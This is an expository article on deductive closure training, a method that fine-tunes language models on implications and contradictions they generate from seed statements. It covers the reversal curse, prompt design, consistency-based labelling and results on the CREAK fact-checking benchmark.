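# Deductive closure training: fine-tuning language models on implications they generate themselves

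## Why a model that learns a fact may miss what follows from it

Deductive closure training (DCT) fine-tunes a language model on the consequences of a fact as well as on the fact itself. The model generates the consequences and checks them, then is trained further on those that pass. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method because a model can learn a fact and miss what follows from it. For example, a model fine-tuned on the sentence "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" will almost always name Jennifer Lawrence's mother correctly, but will almost always fail when asked who Karen Lawrence's child is. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B, the model in that paper, answered 95% of such questions correctly in the trained order and 2% in the reversed order. When the prompt includes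 the sentence, even much smaller models can easily answer the reversed question.

Language models infer far more from a fact in their prompt (*in context*) than from the same fact stored in their parameters by training (*in weights*), and DCT exploits that gap.

### What next-token training rewards

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a new and usually much smaller body of text. The exercise is normally next-token prediction. The model processes a text from left to right, and at each token (a word or a piece of one) training adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ training maximises

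$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before position $t$. For the sentence "A is B" this sum contains a term for B given "A is". It also contains a term for A, but only given whatever precedes A, which in a one-sentence document is nothing. No term rewards the model for producing A after B, and that is the probability a reversed question depends on. Since "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings, the laws of probability do not tie them together either. Training can push the probability of B after A close to 1 and leave the probability of A after B where it was.

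A network could still link the two directions through its internal representations, just as a person who learns who someone's mother is also learns whose mother she is. Whether language models do this has to be tested by experiment.

### The reversal curse

Language models mostly do not infer what follows from the facts they are trained on. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named one such failure, in which a model trained on a fact in one order cannot answer questions that need the other order.

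For their main experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 invent fictitious people, each with one unique description, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", so that earlier training could not have covered them. The name came first in 30 of the facts and the description came first in another 30, and each fact had 30 paraphrases in the same order. A further group of facts appeared in both orders to hint that such facts are reversible, but this did not help. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the whole set and asked about the facts in new wording. When the question followed the trained order, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name for 96.7% of the description-first facts and the right description for 50.0% of the name-first facts. The second figure is lower partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When the question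 reversed the order, the scores were 0.1% for description-first facts and 0.0% for name-first facts.

Exact matching could miss partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name, given its description, with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of twelve training runs, three for each of four model sizes. With only thirty names per run, the test could have missed a weak effect, but in eleven of the runs the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. Neither a search over training settings nor a much larger dataset of 40,000 documents changed the result.

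The same pattern appeared with instructions. Llama-1 models trained on rules of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" followed them on more than 80% of held-out questions. When the rule put the answer first ("Answer with [answer] when you see [question]"), accuracy stayed below 7%.

In the control condition, the prompt contained the statement, preceded by three worked demonstrations. GPT-3 models of every size, including one with only 350 million parameters, then reversed the invented facts with 97% to 100% accuracy. So the models could make the inference, but they failed to make it from facts they had learned through fine-tuning.

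Evidence from facts about real people is more tentative. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities and got an answer 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 child–parent pairs. When given the parent, GPT-4 named the child at least once in ten attempts for 33% of the pairs, and in 28% of single attempts on average. Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the training text, and GPT-4's training to protect private individuals may have suppressed some answers. Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same gap between the two directions.

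### Is the training objective to blame?

If next-token prediction causes the failure, then training on the same data with a different objective should prevent it. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* on GLM, a model family that supports both next-token prediction and blank infilling, in which the model restores a missing span and can use the text on both sides of it. After next-token training on the invented celebrities, GLM scored 0% on reversed questions. After blank infilling, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 88% and the 10-billion-parameter version scored 74%.

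Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, reproduced the contrast in one-layer networks. They trained the networks on sequences containing a lower-case letter and its upper-case partner, always in that order, with filler between and around them. The left-to-right network was over 99% accurate in the trained order and exactly 0% accurate in reverse. A network trained to fill blanks anywhere in the sequence reached 34% to 56% in reverse, depending on sequence length.

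Left-to-right models seem to lack one specific thing, which is training in predicting the entity that a reversed question asks for from the rest of the fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models with masking but never masked that entity, so the models never had to predict it. Reversal accuracy, which had ranged from 17% to 100% without this restriction, fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test. Even the successful models seem to have stored each fact twice. Their internal representations of the forward and reversed facts were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably distinguish true forward–reverse pairs from certain unrelated or loosely related ones.

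Left-to-right models can partly overcome this failure. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks by changing the recipe for its training data. Researchers disagree somewhat about the deeper cause. The controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) suggest that the cause is word order rather than difficulty with inverse relations as such, since models trained on both orders did about equally well in each. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture instead that transformers, the standard network design for language models, form inconsistent and entangled representations of a concept. The two accounts may be compatible. The training objective doesn't reward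 the reversed direction, and such representations would explain why learning a fact in one direction doesn't carry over to the other.

The practical lesson for DCT from Coda-Forno and colleagues is that the model has to predict A from B somewhere in training. One can change the objective to require this, or keep next-token prediction and add text in which A comes after B.

### Newer models and other inferences

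Newer models than those Berglund and colleagues tested also fail this way. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrities and had it choose among four names for each description. It scored near zero, well below chance, because it always chose names that had appeared as answers in training. With the entire dataset in its prompt, the model was nearly perfect. Gemma-3 4B, which Coda-Forno and colleagues used, also stays near 0% after next-token training.

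The most recent model in these tests is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) found that after ordinary fine-tuning on the celebrity data, it could not answer reversed questions, and allowing sixteen attempts per question did not help. They then trained a version to reason at length before answering, which helped somewhat. This version listed people it could recall, recited each one's description in the trained direction, and stopped when one fitted, so it was still not really reversing the facts. Its accuracy on a single attempt remained low, and the version with the data in its prompt still did best. The stronger models released in 2026 are expected to share the weakness because of how they were probably trained, not because of a direct test.

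Reversal is the cleanest case, but models also fail to combine facts they have learned. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught six Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models facts from biomedical and academic databases. The models recalled at least 97% of the single facts. When a question required two facts in sequence, such as which gene is expressed in embryos and which drug targets that gene, accuracy was between 5% and 18%. The information was at least partly present. When the researchers copied a model's internal representation of the starting entity from one layer to another, choosing the most effective pair of layers with hindsight, accuracy at least doubled for every model. A failed two-step inference may therefore be a different kind of fault from a failed reversal, where Berglund and colleagues could detect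 no trace of the answer in the output probabilities.

Lampinen and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning does allow some reversals when the fact belongs to a wider body of related facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" with the help of another training sentence, "eagles have wings". A fair test of reversal itself therefore needs *strict reversals*, questions that no chain of other trained facts can answer.

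### Coherence, completeness and closure

Akyürek and colleagues call a language model *coherent* if any two statements to which it assigns high probability are logically compatible. A model that labels both "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland" as true is incoherent. When simply prompted, Llama-2-7B labelled both statements in such a pair as true 34% of the time.

A model is *complete* if, whenever it assigns high probability to a statement P that implies Q, it also assigns high probability to Q. For example, a complete model that assigns high probability to "Charlie Chaplin lived from 1889 to 1977" also assigns high probability to "Charlie Chaplin was dead by 1990." The reversal curse is a failure of completeness.

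A model with both properties is *closed* under deduction, and the *deductive closure* of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Suppose a model still gives Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, and in late 2022 a developer updates it with the fact that Rishi Sunak is now prime minister. If the model is closed, "the prime minister's wife is Akshata Murty" becomes probable after the update, and "the prime minister's wife is Carrie Johnson" stops being probable.

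This ideal is slightly loose, because a long true sentence has a low probability as a string of words. In practice, researchers check whether a model answers questions correctly or labels statements as true. The closure of even a few facts is also infinite, so no training set could contain it. Akyürek and colleagues call closure a necessary condition for truthfulness, but it does not guarantee truth, since a consistent fiction also meets it.

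### Inference at training time

While a fact is in the prompt, a model can state much of what follows from it. DCT tries to move the model closer to closure by having it do this once, before training, and turning the results into training text. The starting fact is the *seed statement*. An *implication* is a statement that the model generates as following from the seed, whether logic strictly requires it or it is only plausible. The implications may include a *reversed statement*, such as "Karen Lawrence is the mother of Jennifer Lawrence", which trains the model to make a prediction that the original sentence does not. The model also generates contradictions of the seed, judges which statements are true, and is then fine-tuned on the result. At test time, the user asks the question with nothing extra in the prompt. In the example that opened this section, DCT raised accuracy on reversed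 questions from 2% to 48%.

Lampinen and colleagues, who use a closely related procedure, argue that a model can learn from its own output because computation can make information more accessible without adding to it. The training sentence already implied the reversed fact, but in a form that next-token training could not use.

### Where the seeds come from, and what "label-free" means

A seed can come from a trusted source, such as a reference work or a set of claims that people have already verified. DCT then treats the seed as true and discards any generated statement that conflicts with it. In one experiment, Akyürek and colleagues drew 20 claims from a fact-checking dataset and kept the true ones as seeds. People had already labelled those claims, so the procedure was *label-free* only in the sense that no human or reference answer determined which of the *generated* statements were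 true.

When a developer wants to insert a new fact, the seed is treated as true, even if it is false in the real world. Researchers often test such updates with invented changes, such as that the basketball player Chauncey Billups plays pesäpallo, a Finnish relative of baseball. Developers can't check the consequences of an invented change against a reference work, so they have to rely more on the model's own judgement, although a person still chose the seed.

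The model can also generate the seeds itself when asked for ten factual claims. Any of these may be wrong, so DCT doesn't assume that a seed is true and lets the model reject it along with its implications. Akyürek and colleagues call this version fully unsupervised, though its prompts still contain a few human judgements. The prompt for assessing a claim begins with five labelled examples, including that Alan Alda is an actor (true) and that World War II began in 1965 (false). These examples show the model what the task is but give no information about the claims it has to assess.

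Training without labels is appealing because it saves money, but also because human supervision works only when people can tell a right answer from a wrong one. As models take on questions that their users cannot check, labels become scarcer and less reliable, and training on them can reward answers that merely look right. DCT relies instead on the model's judgement of whether one statement follows from another or conflicts with it. Akyürek and colleagues start from the premise that language models judge such relations more reliably than they judge plain facts. If that also holds for hard questions, a model's self-consistency could replace some of the missing labels. The paper's experiments use facts that people can easily look up, which makes it possible to score the method but leaves the harder case untested.

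## How the model generates implications and reversed statements

Akyürek and colleagues use a few-shot prompt to make the model write out what a seed statement implies. The prompt contains a short instruction, one to five worked examples, and the seed. Their model, Llama-2-7B, is a base model, which means it continues text and has not been specially trained to follow instructions. The prompt therefore ends with a heading such as "Logical implications:", so that after the worked examples the most likely continuation is a list of implications.

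### From one seed to a set of statements

Each seed goes through the model twice, once with a prompt for implications and once with a prompt for contradictions. For a seed $s_i$, let $p_{\mathrm{imp}}(r \mid s_i)$ be the probability that the model continues the implication prompt and the seed with the statement $r$, and let $p_{\mathrm{con}}(r \mid s_i)$ be the same for the contradiction prompt. The model samples $m$ implications and $n$ contradictions,

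$$a_1, \dots, a_m \sim p_{\mathrm{imp}}(\cdot \mid s_i), \qquad b_1, \dots, b_n \sim p_{\mathrm{con}}(\cdot \mid s_i),$$

where the sign $\sim$ means that it draws them at random according to those probabilities. Together with the seed they form the related set

$$R_i = \{s_i, a_1, \dots, a_m, b_1, \dots, b_n\}.$$

At this stage, any statement the model writes in response to the implication prompt counts as an implication. Only the later checks test whether it follows. The set includes the seed so that the checks cover it too.

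The related set is a small random sample of what follows from a seed, so a second run would give a different set. Akyürek and colleagues also did not have the model draw further implications from its implications, although they mention this as a possible extension.

Two settings, temperature and top-p, control how random the sample is. The model writes one token at a time, and a temperature $\tau$ replaces each token's probability $p$ with a value proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, so temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the likelier tokens. Top-p then keeps the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability and drops the rest. For implications and contradictions, the researchers used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. At that temperature, a token four times as likely as another becomes about ten times as likely.

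When the model also generated the seed statements, the researchers raised the temperature to 0.9 for more variety. They asked it for ten claims at a time, ten times, and removed the duplicates. Adding implications and contradictions then enlarged the training set from 93 generated statements to 586.

The contradictions are useful mainly for fact-checking, where a statement the model labels false becomes a training example with the answer "false". When a developer inserts a new fact, DCT fine-tunes only on the seed and its implications.

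### What the prompts contain

The general implication prompt has one worked example. Its claim is that Cleopatra was the last active ruler of Ptolemaic Egypt, from 51 to 30 BC, and its three implications are that she was one of the kingdom's rulers, that Egypt had a female ruler in that period, and that the kingdom ended in 30 BC. Only the first follows from the wording alone. The second also depends on knowing that Cleopatra was a woman, and the third assumes that the kingdom ended with its last active ruler, so "implication" has a loose meaning here. The example doesn't include the reversed statement, "The last active ruler of Ptolemaic Egypt was Cleopatra."

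The contradiction prompt uses the same claim and calls for sentences that closely resemble but contradict it. Its examples make Cleopatra the first ruler instead of the last, change the dates from BC to AD, and make her the last ruler's daughter. Because the topic and style stay the same, a model has to attend to the changed detail to label these sentences correctly.

Researchers still use general prompts of this type. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call implications the "canonical format" for *self-edits*, texts that a model writes from a passage and is then fine-tuned on. They simply ask the model for several implications, and its output mixes inferences with restatements of the passage. *SPA* (2026) and *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) use almost identical wording, requesting implications "derived directly or indirectly from the content".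 The prompts include no worked examples to show what counts as an implication.

### From a list to training text

The model writes each implication with the seed in its prompt, but DCT then trains it on the implication without the seed. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found that this omission matters. They had Qwen 2.5 models generate paraphrases, implications and question–answer pairs from invented news items, then fine-tuned the models on the results. When each training example began with the news item, the models learned almost nothing. The researchers attribute this to the model's ability to predict the answer from the preceding text, which leaves training little to correct.

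Lampinen and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. Splitting documents into single-sentence training examples helped after they had added generated rephrasings and inferences, but without those additions it sometimes made the results worse.

*Self-Consolidating Language Models* samples one list per passage, splits it into at most 30 lines, and adds the passage itself as one more training text. It also puts the passage's title in front of every generated line, which may make the recipe a poor fit for reversal. If the title is a person's name, a reversed statement that ends in that name probably teaches the model little, because the name already appears at the start.

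### Correlative implications

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE*, a benchmark for a harder task, in which a model has to combine a new fact with facts it already knows. They write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and an edit replaces the object. Each question follows a chain of two to four facts, where the object of one is the subject of the next. For the counterfactual part, they chose the new object at random from those that fit the relation, so some edits are very strange. One changes the creator of the film *WALL-E* from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, the eighteenth-century engineer.

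Implications of the edit alone would rarely answer such questions, so for this task Akyürek and colleagues wrote a prompt for what they call *correlative implications*. The model first lists five facts related to the claim, then gives five implications of the claim and those facts together. The worked example starts from the false claim that Stephen Hawking was born and raised in Russia. The related facts are Russia's language, head of state, continents, capital and currency. The implications apply these facts to Hawking; one is that the capital of his home country is Moscow.

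Listing the facts first puts them in the model's context, where it can combine them far more reliably than it can from its weights alone. Another few-shot prompt turns each implication into a question, and the model trains on that question with the implication as its answer.

The plain implication prompt for MQuAKE also uses the Hawking claim, but without the list of facts. Both versions contain nested descriptions, such as "the country where Stephen Hawking was born", that resemble the benchmark's questions. These prompts are therefore closer to MQuAKE than the Cleopatra prompt is to the reversal test.

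Correlative implications can be wrong because they rely on related facts from the model's memory, which another edit may have changed. In the *WALL-E* example, a second edit moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The prompt contains only one claim at a time, so a model given the claim about Watt would probably place the university in Glasgow and write an implication that the second edit makes false. Of the 9,218 items in the full counterfactual dataset, 59% involve more than one edit.

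### What the model wrote for the edits

Akyürek and colleagues annotated about 350 generated statements from several experiments by hand. For the MQuAKE edits they compared the two prompts:

| Share of generated statements | Plain implications | Correlative implications |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly implied by the edit | 30% | 36% |
| Plausible given the edit | 78% | 69% |
| Containing new information from the model | 24% | 33% |

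The categories overlap. If every strict implication also counts as plausible, then 48% of the plain implications were plausible but not strictly implied, and 22% were implausible. For correlative implications, the figures are 33% and 31%. Listing related facts first seems to have produced a higher proportion of both strict implications and implausible ones.

These differences are small for a sample of this size. With a hundred statements per prompt, for example, a six-point gap could easily arise by chance. The paper's main text gives the increase in new information as about 50%, but the annotated shares imply closer to 40%.

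The low share of strict implications is partly due to the prompt. Of the five implications in the plain Hawking example, two (that he knows Russian and that he has a Russian passport) are only likely, and one adds the name of Russia's head of state. A model that imitates this example well will write a similar mixture. With the Cleopatra prompt on the fact-checking seeds, the annotators judged 74 of 100 implications and contradictions valid. Of the 33 that passed the double-check, they judged 27 valid.

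### How Chauncey Billups came to be born in Finland

When given the false edit that the basketball player Chauncey Billups plays pesäpallo, the model generated the statement that he was born in Finland. Akyürek and colleagues attribute this inference to the model's background knowledge that pesäpallo is popular there.

An *entailed* statement has to be true if the edit is true. "The sport that Chauncey Billups plays is pesäpallo" is entailed, and so is "Chauncey Billups plays a sport."

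The popularity of pesäpallo in Finland is *imported background knowledge*, a fact that the edit doesn't contain. Together, the edit and this fact entail that Billups plays a sport that is popular in Finland. MQuAKE tests this type of consequence, and correlative implications should supply it.

The birthplace is a *plausible guess*. Finland would be a sensible guess if all one knew about someone was that they played pesäpallo, but it doesn't follow from the edit and the background fact together, because people also play the sport in Sweden, Germany and Australia. Billups was born in Denver, and the edit changed only his sport. Under MQuAKE's rules, facts outside the edits stay the same, so training on this guess could replace a fact the model had right with an error.

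Such guesses are easier to defend when the seed is real news than when it is an invented edit. Akyürek and colleagues count a text as implied when it is true with high probability given the seed, and people also revise related beliefs when they learn something surprising. If Billups really had made a career in pesäpallo, one might reasonably wonder whether he grew up in Finland. But no actual events lie behind an invented edit, and the model has much better evidence about the birthplace than about the sport.

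### Why a general prompt produces few reversals

For the reversal experiments, Akyürek and colleagues reused the Cleopatra prompt unchanged. The model wrote a reversed statement for 22% of the "X's parent is Y" seeds, 43% of the seeds that put a description before the person, and only 6% of those that put the person first.

Most of the other implications were paraphrases or trivial facts, such as that Jennifer Lawrence has a mother. Some were almost reversals. For example, from "Sadie Frost's mother is Mary Davidson", the model generated the implication that Mary Davidson is the mother of a British actress. This puts the parent first, but it doesn't train the model to produce Sadie Frost's name, because the sentence leaves her name out.

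The model can probably reverse statements, since even the much smaller GPT-3 model that Berglund and colleagues tested could reverse facts in its prompt. But their prompt demonstrated reversal, and the Cleopatra prompt doesn't. It has room for three implications of any kind, so the model can give paraphrases instead of reversals.

A more specific likely cause of the gap between 43% and 6% is that models tend to begin sentences with the person. Reversing "The ninth Chancellor of Germany was Olaf Scholz" gives a sentence that starts with Scholz, while reversing "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" gives one that starts with the office.

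Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, measured this preference in a different task. They gave Llama-2 and Vicuna chat models multiple-choice questions about the invented celebrities and told them to write the most relevant fact before answering. Even when both the training sentence and the question put the description first, the models made the name the subject of the recalled fact in 71% to 89% of cases. For real celebrities the share was above 90%. The names in the answer options may have encouraged this, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't prove it for generated implications. Parent statements need another explanation, since they begin with a person in either order.

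A low temperature would strengthen any such preference. Akyürek and colleagues leave open whether more sampling would help, but it would probably help unevenly. If every seed of a given type had the same chance of a reversal on each independent run, ten runs would produce at least one reversal for 92% of the parent statements but only 46% of the person-to-description statements. The real gain would probably be smaller, because models repeat themselves and some seeds may almost never produce a reversal.

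### Prompts that call for reversals

Lampinen and colleagues use two prompts that differ in how much text they give the model. With the *local* prompt, the model gets one sentence and generates new statements and rephrasings that follow from that sentence alone. The instruction doesn't mention reversal, but three of the six inferences in the worked examples are reversals. For instance, from "trillips are taller than zax", the model should infer that zax are shorter than trillips. The prompt also restricts the model to logic and language, whether or not the things in the sentence exist. This restriction should rule out a guess like Billups's birthplace.

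The *global* prompt contains the whole training set, followed by one target document, and instructs the model to list all the consequences of that document as explicitly as possible. This lets the model link facts from different documents. For example, it can combine "gruds are abmes" from one document with "abmes are rony" from another to conclude that gruds are rony (the researchers replaced real words with nonsense). The local prompt gives the model only one of these premises.

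Correlative implications also combine two facts, but the second comes from the model's memory. This works for Russia and Moscow, but the model has no stored facts about gruds, so the global prompt supplies the missing one from the training set. The global prompt would also show a conflicting edit, such as the University of Glasgow's move to Beijing.

The global prompt can take much more computation because each document needs its own prompt containing all the documents. The amount of text to process therefore grows with the square of the number of documents, unless the system can reuse its processing of the shared part. Lampinen and colleagues found the global prompt somewhat better overall on their largest benchmark.

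Asking for reversals can also produce false statements, because a valid reversal has to change the relation as well as the order. Jeon and colleagues write the original fact as $A\,R\,B$ and its reversal as $B\,R^{-1}A$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse relation. For example, "eagles are birds" should become "birds include eagles". A model that only swaps the nouns writes "birds are eagles", which is false. The local prompt's examples do show the relation changing, from "taller" to "shorter". The invented celebrities are an easy case because each description belongs to exactly one person.

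The main objection to such prompts is that they build knowledge of the test into the training data. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the person writing the prompt must know in advance which inferences will matter, and must write another prompt when the task changes. The generated text may also reproduce the test questions. They therefore left generated training data out of their experiment on the celebrities. Akyürek and colleagues kept their prompt general because they expected that one tailored to the benchmark could trivially regenerate all its test examples, and they wanted to see how well a general one would work.

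This objection matters most when researchers treat accuracy on reversed questions as evidence that a model has learned to infer. A developer who only wants correct answers loses nothing if the training data already contained them. But the developer still has to anticipate that people will ask the reversed question and spend compute generating a reversal of every fact.

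## How the model decides which of its statements to trust

About a quarter of the statements that Llama-2-7B generated from the fact-checking seeds were invalid, so DCT checks statements in two steps before training on them. In the *double-check*, the model is prompted again to judge whether the seed implies or contradicts a generated statement. *Consistency evaluation* then labels the seed and its generated statements true or false, choosing the most probable combination of labels that doesn't violate the logical relations between them. The same model generates the statements and carries out both checks, without reference answers.

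### Does the statement follow from the seed?

The double-check prompt contains two claims and instructs the model to discuss them briefly before giving a verdict. The version for implications has two worked examples. In one, a building taller than 800 metres must also be taller than 700 metres. In the other, "Orange is a fruit" does not imply "Orange is an apple", because not all fruit are apples. A separate prompt covers contradictions. One of its examples is a pair of claims that only look contradictory, since a building can be both taller than 800 metres and shorter than 1,000. DCT discards a statement unless the model confirms the relation with high probability.

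The double-check tests only the relation between two claims, so a false seed can pass together with false implications that follow from it. The check is optional, and Akyürek and colleagues ran their fact-checking experiments with and without it.

### Choosing the most probable consistent labels

Consistency evaluation starts by estimating the probability that each statement is true. The prompt contains the five labelled examples described earlier, then the statement and the word "Label:". DCT takes the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" as the next word and rescales them to add up to 1. The prompt for an implication doesn't include the seed, so the resulting probability is for the implication alone.

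An assignment $T$ gives every statement $r$ in the related set $R_i$ a label $t_r$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. The probability of the whole assignment is the product

$$p(T \mid R_i) = \prod_{r \in R_i} p(t_r \mid r).$$

A second function, $c(T)$, is 1 if the assignment is consistent and 0 if it isn't. If the seed is true, all its implications must be true and all its contradictions false. If the seed is false, any labels are allowed, because a false claim can have true consequences. "Paris is in Italy" is false, for example, but it implies that Paris is in Europe. DCT picks

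$$T^{*} = \arg\max_{T}\; c(T)\, p(T \mid R_i).$$

In practice this comes down to comparing two numbers. Let $p$ be the truth probability of the seed, $q_j$ that of implication $j$, and $w_k$ that of contradiction $k$. Only one consistent assignment has a true seed, and its probability is

$$p \prod_j q_j \prod_k (1 - w_k).$$

If the seed is false, every other statement can take whichever label the model finds likelier, so the best assignment has probability

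$$(1-p) \prod_j \max(q_j, 1-q_j) \prod_k \max(w_k, 1-w_k).$$

Dividing one by the other shows when the seed keeps its "true" label:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;>\; \prod_j \max\!\left(1, \frac{1-q_j}{q_j}\right) \prod_k \max\!\left(1, \frac{w_k}{1-w_k}\right).$$

The left side is the odds that the seed is true. On the right, an implication that the model rates as probable contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect. An improbable implication or a probable contradiction contributes a factor above 1, which raises the odds that the seed needs to be accepted. The generated statements can therefore lead the method to reject a seed that the model rated above 50%, but never to accept one rated below 50%, however many true consequences it has.

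### Three worked cases

One of the seeds that Akyürek and colleagues use as an illustration is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", with the implication "The UK is famous for country music". Suppose the model also generates the contradiction "Country music originated in the United States", and that its truth probabilities are 0.6 for the seed, 0.3 for the implication and 0.7 for the contradiction. There are eight possible assignments:

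| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Consistent? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | no | 0.126 |
| true | true | false | yes | 0.054 |
| true | false | true | no | 0.294 |
| true | false | false | no | 0.126 |
| false | true | true | yes | 0.084 |
| false | true | false | yes | 0.036 |
| false | false | true | yes | 0.196 |
| false | false | false | yes | 0.084 |

If the model labelled each statement separately, it would choose the third row, which has the highest probability but is inconsistent. The most probable consistent assignment labels the seed false. Its probability is 0.196, compared with 0.054 for the only consistent assignment that labels the seed true. The model was wrong about the seed when asked directly, but its answers about the other two statements were enough to correct the mistake.

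A true seed can be rejected in the same way. Suppose its truth probability is again 0.6 and each of its $k$ implications has a probability of 0.45, so the model is nearly undecided about them. The seed is accepted only if $0.6 \times 0.45^k$ is greater than $0.4 \times 0.55^k$. With two implications it is narrowly accepted, by 0.1215 to 0.1210. With three it is rejected, by 0.067 to 0.055.

This is a weakness of the method, because the researcher chooses the number of implications, and that number has nothing to do with whether the seed is true. The product also treats the implications as independent evidence. If all three are paraphrases of one another, as many generated implications are, the product counts one slight doubt three times.

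An invalid implication can make DCT reject a true statement. Suppose the model generates "Orange is an apple" as an implication of the seed "Orange is a fruit", and gives the seed a probability of 0.95 and the implication 0.02. Calling the seed true means calling the implication true as well, which scores 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. Calling both false scores 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, so DCT rejects the seed. The double-check is meant to remove invalid implications before this scoring.

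The third case is a false seed that the model firmly believes. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", 0.8 to the implication that an astronaut standing there could see it, and 0.2 to the contradiction that nobody could. Keeping the seed scores 0.576 and rejecting it scores 0.064, so the model trains on the false seed and its false implication. Consistency evaluation tests only whether the model's judgements agree with each other, so it doesn't catch an error that they all support.

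A confident seed also lets the model learn from this step. Suppose the seed has a probability of 0.9 and its one implication 0.3. Labeling both true scores 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3), while labeling both false scores 0.07 (0.1 × 0.7), so the implication gets the label "true" although the model rated it as probably false. This corrects a mistake if the seed is right and the inference is valid, but it can replace a correct belief with an error if the seed is wrong.

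### What remains when the seed is fixed as true

When a seed comes from a trusted source, or is an edit that a developer wants to insert, DCT labels it true in advance. The only consistent assignment then makes every implication true and every contradiction false, so the truth probabilities can't change the outcome.

Consistency evaluation therefore only discards statements that conflict with the seed. Under the formula, a statement's label depends only on which prompt produced it. A statement from the implication prompt is labeled true even if the model would assign it a 1% probability of being true.

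This is necessary for edits, because a model that knows Chauncey Billups as a basketball player would probably reject the claim that he plays pesäpallo, along with everything that follows from it. But it also means that the guess that Billups was born in Finland goes into the training data no matter how sure the model is that he was born in Denver. Only the double-check could keep that guess out, and Akyürek and colleagues report results with the double-check only for fact-checking.

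### The fine-tuning objective

Once every statement has a label, DCT fine-tunes the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_{i} \sum_{r \in R_i} t_r \log p_\theta(r).$$

Statements with the label 0 drop out of the sum. For the others, $\log p_\theta(r)$ is the usual next-token objective, so the model learns to produce the accepted statements. A statement that DCT accepted by a tiny margin has the same weight as one it accepted by a wide margin. Akyürek and colleagues suggest two refinements that they didn't test. One would compute a probability for each statement instead of a hard label, and the other would train the model to give true statements a higher probability than false ones.

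For fact-checking, DCT also trains on the rejected statements, with "false" as the correct answer. One label sometimes outnumbers the other, so the researchers used weighted sampling. They trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In most of the fact-checking experiments, they made about 30 passes through the data.

### Results on CREAK

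CREAK is a dataset of true and false claims about people, places and other entities. Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on CREAK's 1,371 development claims and measured the share it labelled correctly. The table gives averages over three runs and the spread between runs.

| Setting and method | Generated statements | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsupervised** | | |
| Prompting, no fine-tuning | – | 71.7 ± 0.0 |
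| Seeds only | 93 | 80.0 ± 4.6 |
| Full DCT | 586 | 83.5 ± 3.0 |
| DCT without consistency evaluation | 586 | 77.5 ± 2.8 |
| DCT with double-check | 313 | 83.7 ± 2.2 |
| **Supervised (20 labelled claims)** | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 77.2 ± 5.4 |
| DCT | 40 | 80.6 ± 3.1 |
| DCT with double-check | 14 | 81.7 ± 1.9 |
| Semi-supervised | 586 | 84.9 ± 0.9 |
| **Transductive (unlabelled test claims available)** | | |
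| Consistency evaluation at test time, no fine-tuning | 14,342 | 77.7 ± 0.4 |
| Related claims only | 6,026 | 84.5 ± 0.5 |
| Related claims, implications and contradictions | 28,711 | 80.3 ± 0.4 |
| The same, with double-check | 14,342 | 85.5 ± 0.1 |

Fully unsupervised DCT improves on prompting by 11.8 points. A seeds-only version, in which the model generates seed claims and trains on those it rates as probably true, without any implications or contradictions, improves on prompting by 8.3 points. The 3.5-point difference is smaller than the spread of the seeds-only runs, and Akyürek and colleagues don't find it statistically significant.

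Since the seeds come from the model, they can't add outside information. Fine-tuning may mainly teach a base model to handle the true-or-false task, which it does poorly when given a few examples in a prompt. The supervised baseline, trained on just the true claims among 20 labelled ones, also suggests this. It scored 77.2%, but the spread of 5.4 points makes this weak evidence.

Consistency evaluation seems to matter once the training data includes the implications and contradictions. Without it, accuracy falls to 77.5%, which is significantly below the best unsupervised result and lower than the seeds-only average. The meaning of this drop depends on how this version labels its statements, which the paper doesn't specify. If the labels came from the prompts that generated the statements, the drop shows that DCT needs some judgement of truth. If the model labelled each statement separately,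 the drop shows that the logical relations themselves help.

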